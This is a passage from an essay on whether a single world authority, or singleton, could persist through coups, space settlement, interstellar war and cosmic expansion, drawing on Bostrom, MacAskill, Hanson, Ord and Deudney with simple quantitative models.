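Rulers, states, policies and laws often outlast one another. The Soviet state survived Stalin by 38 years, although his successors abandoned many of his methods. Many Roman emperors were killed while the empire survived. Justinian's legal code outlived his empire, and Napoleon later adapted it and spread it across Europe. In a University of Exeter press release, a researcher on the survival study says that the societies which came through crises and lived much longer "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

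If a coup replaced the government of a united world and the new rulers took over all its powers, the world would still be a singleton. One could object that the old government never met Bostrom's definition, since it failed to prevent a threat to its supremacy. But the weaker reading requires a government only to defeat the threats that exist at the time, and the old government could have done that for centuries before it fell. If coups happened once a century and the world broke up once in 10,000 years, a typical period of unity would include about a hundred governments.

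Rebels who seize the whole government keep the world under one authority, so the rebels who threaten a singleton are those who want to leave it. Estimates of the danger to a singleton based on the records of premodern states are therefore too high, because those records include some changes of government as endings. Preserving a set of values does not guarantee that a singleton will survive, since two independent powers could each preserve the same constitution perfectly with no authority above them. MacAskill cares more about whether values survive than whether any particular regime does, because he is asking how good the future will be.

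## Whether settlement in space prevents a single authority

A united Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies within reach, so it matters whether people unite before or after they settle space. A singleton that formed first could decide who left and on what terms. If independent groups left first, anyone who wanted to unite them would have to catch up with each one and then persuade or defeat it.

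The world may not have much time to unite before space settlement becomes possible. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

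A singleton would have little reason to hurry to settle space. Galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, but the philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies now within reach. A singleton could spend that time working out how to keep its colonies loyal. Rival powers would have more reason to hurry, because whoever left first might claim the nearest stars.

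### Governing at a distance

Slow messages would not be much of an obstacle to a single authority within the solar system. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. That delay rules out a live conversation, but letters took weeks or months to cross the Roman Empire, or the British Empire before the telegraph. Soldiers would need months to get to Mars, about as long as a sailing ship took to get from Britain to India.

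The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, which makes enforcement much harder. If a colony $d$ light years away rebels, the government hears about it $d$ years later. A fleet travelling at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light then takes another $d/v$ years, so the total delay is

$$d + \frac{d}{v}.$$

At a tenth of the speed of light, the fleet would arrive at the nearest star 46 years after the rebellion, and at a star 100 light years away after 1,100 years. By the time the fleet arrived, a rebel economy growing by 1 per cent a year would be 1.6 times its original size at the nearest star and, if nothing limited its growth, more than 50,000 times at the farther one. The government would need forces already in place, and those forces might join the rebels.

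In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that spreading to several planets will probably produce several separate powers that are highly prone to total war. Settlers will need to move asteroids, and anyone who can do that can aim one at a planet, with millions of times the destructive power of all nuclear weapons. People on different worlds may also evolve into different species, which would give them another reason to fight. Deudney recommends giving up large-scale expansion in favour of arms control and security on Earth. In a review, Bleddyn Bowen connects this to Deudney's earlier argument that the threat of nuclear extinction requires people to change how they govern the world.

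In Nautilus, Phil Torres drew on Deudney's work and evolutionary biology to argue that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed" and compares it to that of Thomas Hobbes, who expected war wherever no ruler kept the peace.

Even if Deudney is right, a system of rival worlds so prone to total war might not last. One world could conquer the others, as Qin conquered its rivals, or the wars could kill everyone. His argument is therefore better evidence that new rivals would arise than that they would last.

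Uniting each planet separately would not solve the problem either, because competition would return whenever civilisations from different planets met. Assadi credits this point to Lukas Finnveden.

### Taking the solar system first

Expanding into space could also help one power dominate the others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make its superiority permanent by taking the unclaimed resources of the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting.

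A simple model shows how a short lead could become permanent. Going from the sunlight that falls on Earth to the Sun's whole output takes about 30 doublings. If two powers expand at the same rate, and one is $k$ doublings ahead when they run out of sunlight to claim, the leader ends up with a share of

$$\frac{2^k}{2^k+1}.$$

A leader that is one doubling ahead of its rival gets two thirds of the Sun's energy, and a leader that is ten doublings ahead gets 99.9 per cent. The rival can't catch up later by growing, because no energy is left to claim. This assumes that the rival can neither stop the leader's expansion nor seize what the leader has claimed.

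*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that one nation might win such a race if it already had mines and factories in space while its rivals were struggling to survive. It might also win by making an investment so large that others would consider it ruinous, or by building up slowly and secretly until it was too far ahead. But one commenter on the post guesses that there is enough room for growth on Earth for a leader to gain a decisive advantage without going to space, in which case the resources of the solar system would reinforce a victory it had already won.

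An agreement could prevent a grab for resources in space. Forethought suggests requiring many countries to approve any claim before it is made, perhaps starting when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Like treaties on AI, such an agreement would probably be easier to arrange early.

### A race without a ruler

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled what would happen if nobody controlled expansion to the stars. Colonists settle at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds", spacecraft that can found new colonies. Nobody enforces property rights over empty star systems, so the first seed to arrive keeps the star. Each colony decides for itself when to launch, and colonists either have different values to begin with or can change them.

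Let $R$ be the resources a colony has available for launching, $C$ the cost of each seed, and $A$ the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. While empty stars are plentiful, each colony founds on average

$$G = \frac{R}{CA}$$

new ones. Waiting longer increases $R$, and therefore $G$, but it also slows the colonists down.

Suppose every seed flies 10 light years at half the speed of light and one in 100 survives. One group of colonists waits 100 years at each star, until it can launch 1,000 seeds. Each of its colonies founds ten more, and the group advances 10 light years every 120 years. Another group leaves after 40 years, when it can launch only 100 seeds. On average one of these survives, so the group does not grow, but it advances 10 light years every 60 years and reaches the new stars first.

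Hanson concludes that the colonists at the front will eventually be those who travel at the highest average speed that still lets each colony replace itself. This happens whatever most of the original colonists wanted, because those who stay to do something else with a star fall behind. A union that formed after the race began would find it very hard to bring in the colonists at the front, since they would already be moving as fast as anyone could sustain. Hanson expects very few colonists to remain far behind them, and expects those few to be hurrying to catch up.

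The model assumes that colonies are independent, so it doesn't rule out a singleton forming first. Hanson (2008) later wrote that behaviour at the frontier would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era. The 1998 paper gives a reason to think they might have time to coordinate. If the first colonists already had the preferences that the race would favour, they would not leave the solar system until economic growth there slowed. However, if AI made growth explosive, the slowdown might also come much sooner.

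### Colonies built to stay loyal

A singleton that formed first could avoid the race by sending out only agents that shared its goals and rules. In the scheme MacAskill describes, each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots to build an industrial base at its destination, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If every AGI enforced the same constitution and regularly checked itself against a stored original, the colonies could follow the same rules without orders from home. As long as no colony changed, there would be no differences between them for the selection Hanson describes to act on.

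But the singleton would need an extremely low failure rate. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so with one colony per star and a one in a billion chance of each escaping control, about 100 would escape. A rebel colony surrounded by loyal neighbours might achieve little, but one at the frontier could start the race again. To guard against this, the singleton might have to expand as fast as any rebel could, even if it preferred to go slowly.

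It is debatable whether such scattered colonies would be a single agency. Bostrom counts a population with shared values as an agency in a broad sense. The colonies would also be carrying out a single authority's plan, much as a navy is still one navy when its ships are out of contact and sailing under sealed orders. But no plan can cover everything. If two colonies discovered signs of alien life, one might decide to hide while the other sent a greeting. Both could be following the constitution in good faith, and each might wait thousands of years to hear the other's reasons.

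If, once the messages arrive, both colonies accept a rule for settling the disagreement, such as that the older colony's decision stands, they still belong to one order. If each keeps to its own interpretation and nobody can make either give way, they are two independent powers with a common origin. Like people whose values have converged, the colonies would need a shared procedure for making decisions as well as shared goals to remain one order, and they would need to be able to enforce that procedure locally.

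Letting the colonies accept amendments to their rules from home would be risky, because whoever seized power there could send new orders to all of them. But without amendments, the singleton could never correct a mistake. An amendment would also take 50,000 years to reach a colony 50,000 light years away, which would live under the old law until then.

### Attack and defence between stars

How long an independent colony survived would depend partly on how hard it was to attack. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg points out that a missile fired at somebody on Mars would take months to arrive, which gives the target months to move. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion will always take substantial resources under the known laws of physics, and that conquering occupied star systems would take far more than settling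 empty ones. The blog post *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* concludes that defenders would mostly seem to have the advantage in a fully colonised universe, but its author warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

However, a planet can't move out of the way of an incoming object. A one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light would hit with the energy of about 3 billion tonnes of TNT. Defenders 10 light years away who saw the launch would have 10 years' warning, because the light from it would take 10 years to reach them and the object would take 20. If the object travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would have about five weeks.

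*MAD with Aliens?* (2013) considers war between civilisations around different stars and assumes that no defence is certain to work every time. But an attacker couldn't be sure of killing everyone. People in habitats at the edge of the attacked system, or on colony ships that had already left, might survive and could retaliate. The two sides would also find it very hard to reassure each other, because neither could check the other's claims without visiting.

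If destroying a star system is easy but conquering it is hard, the result could resemble nuclear deterrence, where many powers can destroy one another but none can rule the rest. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that this arrangement would not last. Some weapons or accidents might destroy a whole galaxy, for example through self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. If a million independent systems each had a one in a billion chance per year of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one within 1,000 years would be about 63 per cent. JordanStone concludes that a very effective system of government may have to exist before anyone leaves for the stars. People who believed this would have a strong reason to unite first, although they might still fail.

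All these arguments rely on guesses about machines that nobody has designed. If defence does turn out to be much easier than attack, it will tend to preserve whatever arrangement exists when settlement begins. MacAskill argues that the first owners of star systems could then keep them indefinitely, apart from any they traded or gave away. Easy defence would protect an existing singleton's colonies from outsiders, but it would also protect independent colonies from a would-be singleton. Any colony that broke away would be protected too, so a singleton would have to prevent rebellions that it might be unable to defeat.

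### The limit set by cosmic expansion

Even a singleton with perfectly loyal colonies could not grow forever. The expansion of space is accelerating, and Ord calculates that a signal leaving Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The largest region in which every point can still affect every other has half that radius, about 8.2 billion light years, and contains around 2 billion galaxies.

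Slower ships would reduce the area that a central government could stay in touch with. If ships averaged a fraction $f$ of the speed of light, a colony could send a message home after arriving only if its present distance, in billions of light years, was less than

$$\frac{16.5f}{1+f}.$$

This is about 8.2 at the speed of light and 1.5 at a tenth of it.

These distances shrink over time. Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the space between groups keeps expanding. In about 150 billion years, more than ten times the present age of the universe, nothing will be able to cross from one group to another. Ord estimates that the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, has 55 galaxies. A singleton that wanted to stay larger could move to a big cluster, such as the Virgo cluster, which has about a thousand galaxies, or try to gather more matter in one place while it still could.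 Settlers in nearby groups could exchange messages hundreds of times before losing contact, which could help them keep their goals in harmony.

The limit depends on the expansion continuing to accelerate. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), only an accelerating universe has an event horizon, a boundary beyond which nothing happening now will ever be visible from here. Ord notes that if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, does not behave as the standard model assumes, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. Alternatively, expansion might eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart.

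Isolation between groups of galaxies can rule out one authority over all life from Earth, but it would not make the singleton hypothesis false, because each group could still have its own singleton. A union that had spread across many groups would become many singletons, each with no rival within reach. If independent colonies had spread instead, those within each group could still unite after losing contact with the other groups, and would have trillions of years of starlight in which to do it. Bostrom's prediction that life from Earth will form "a singleton" leaves open whether a singleton in one isolated group would be enough.
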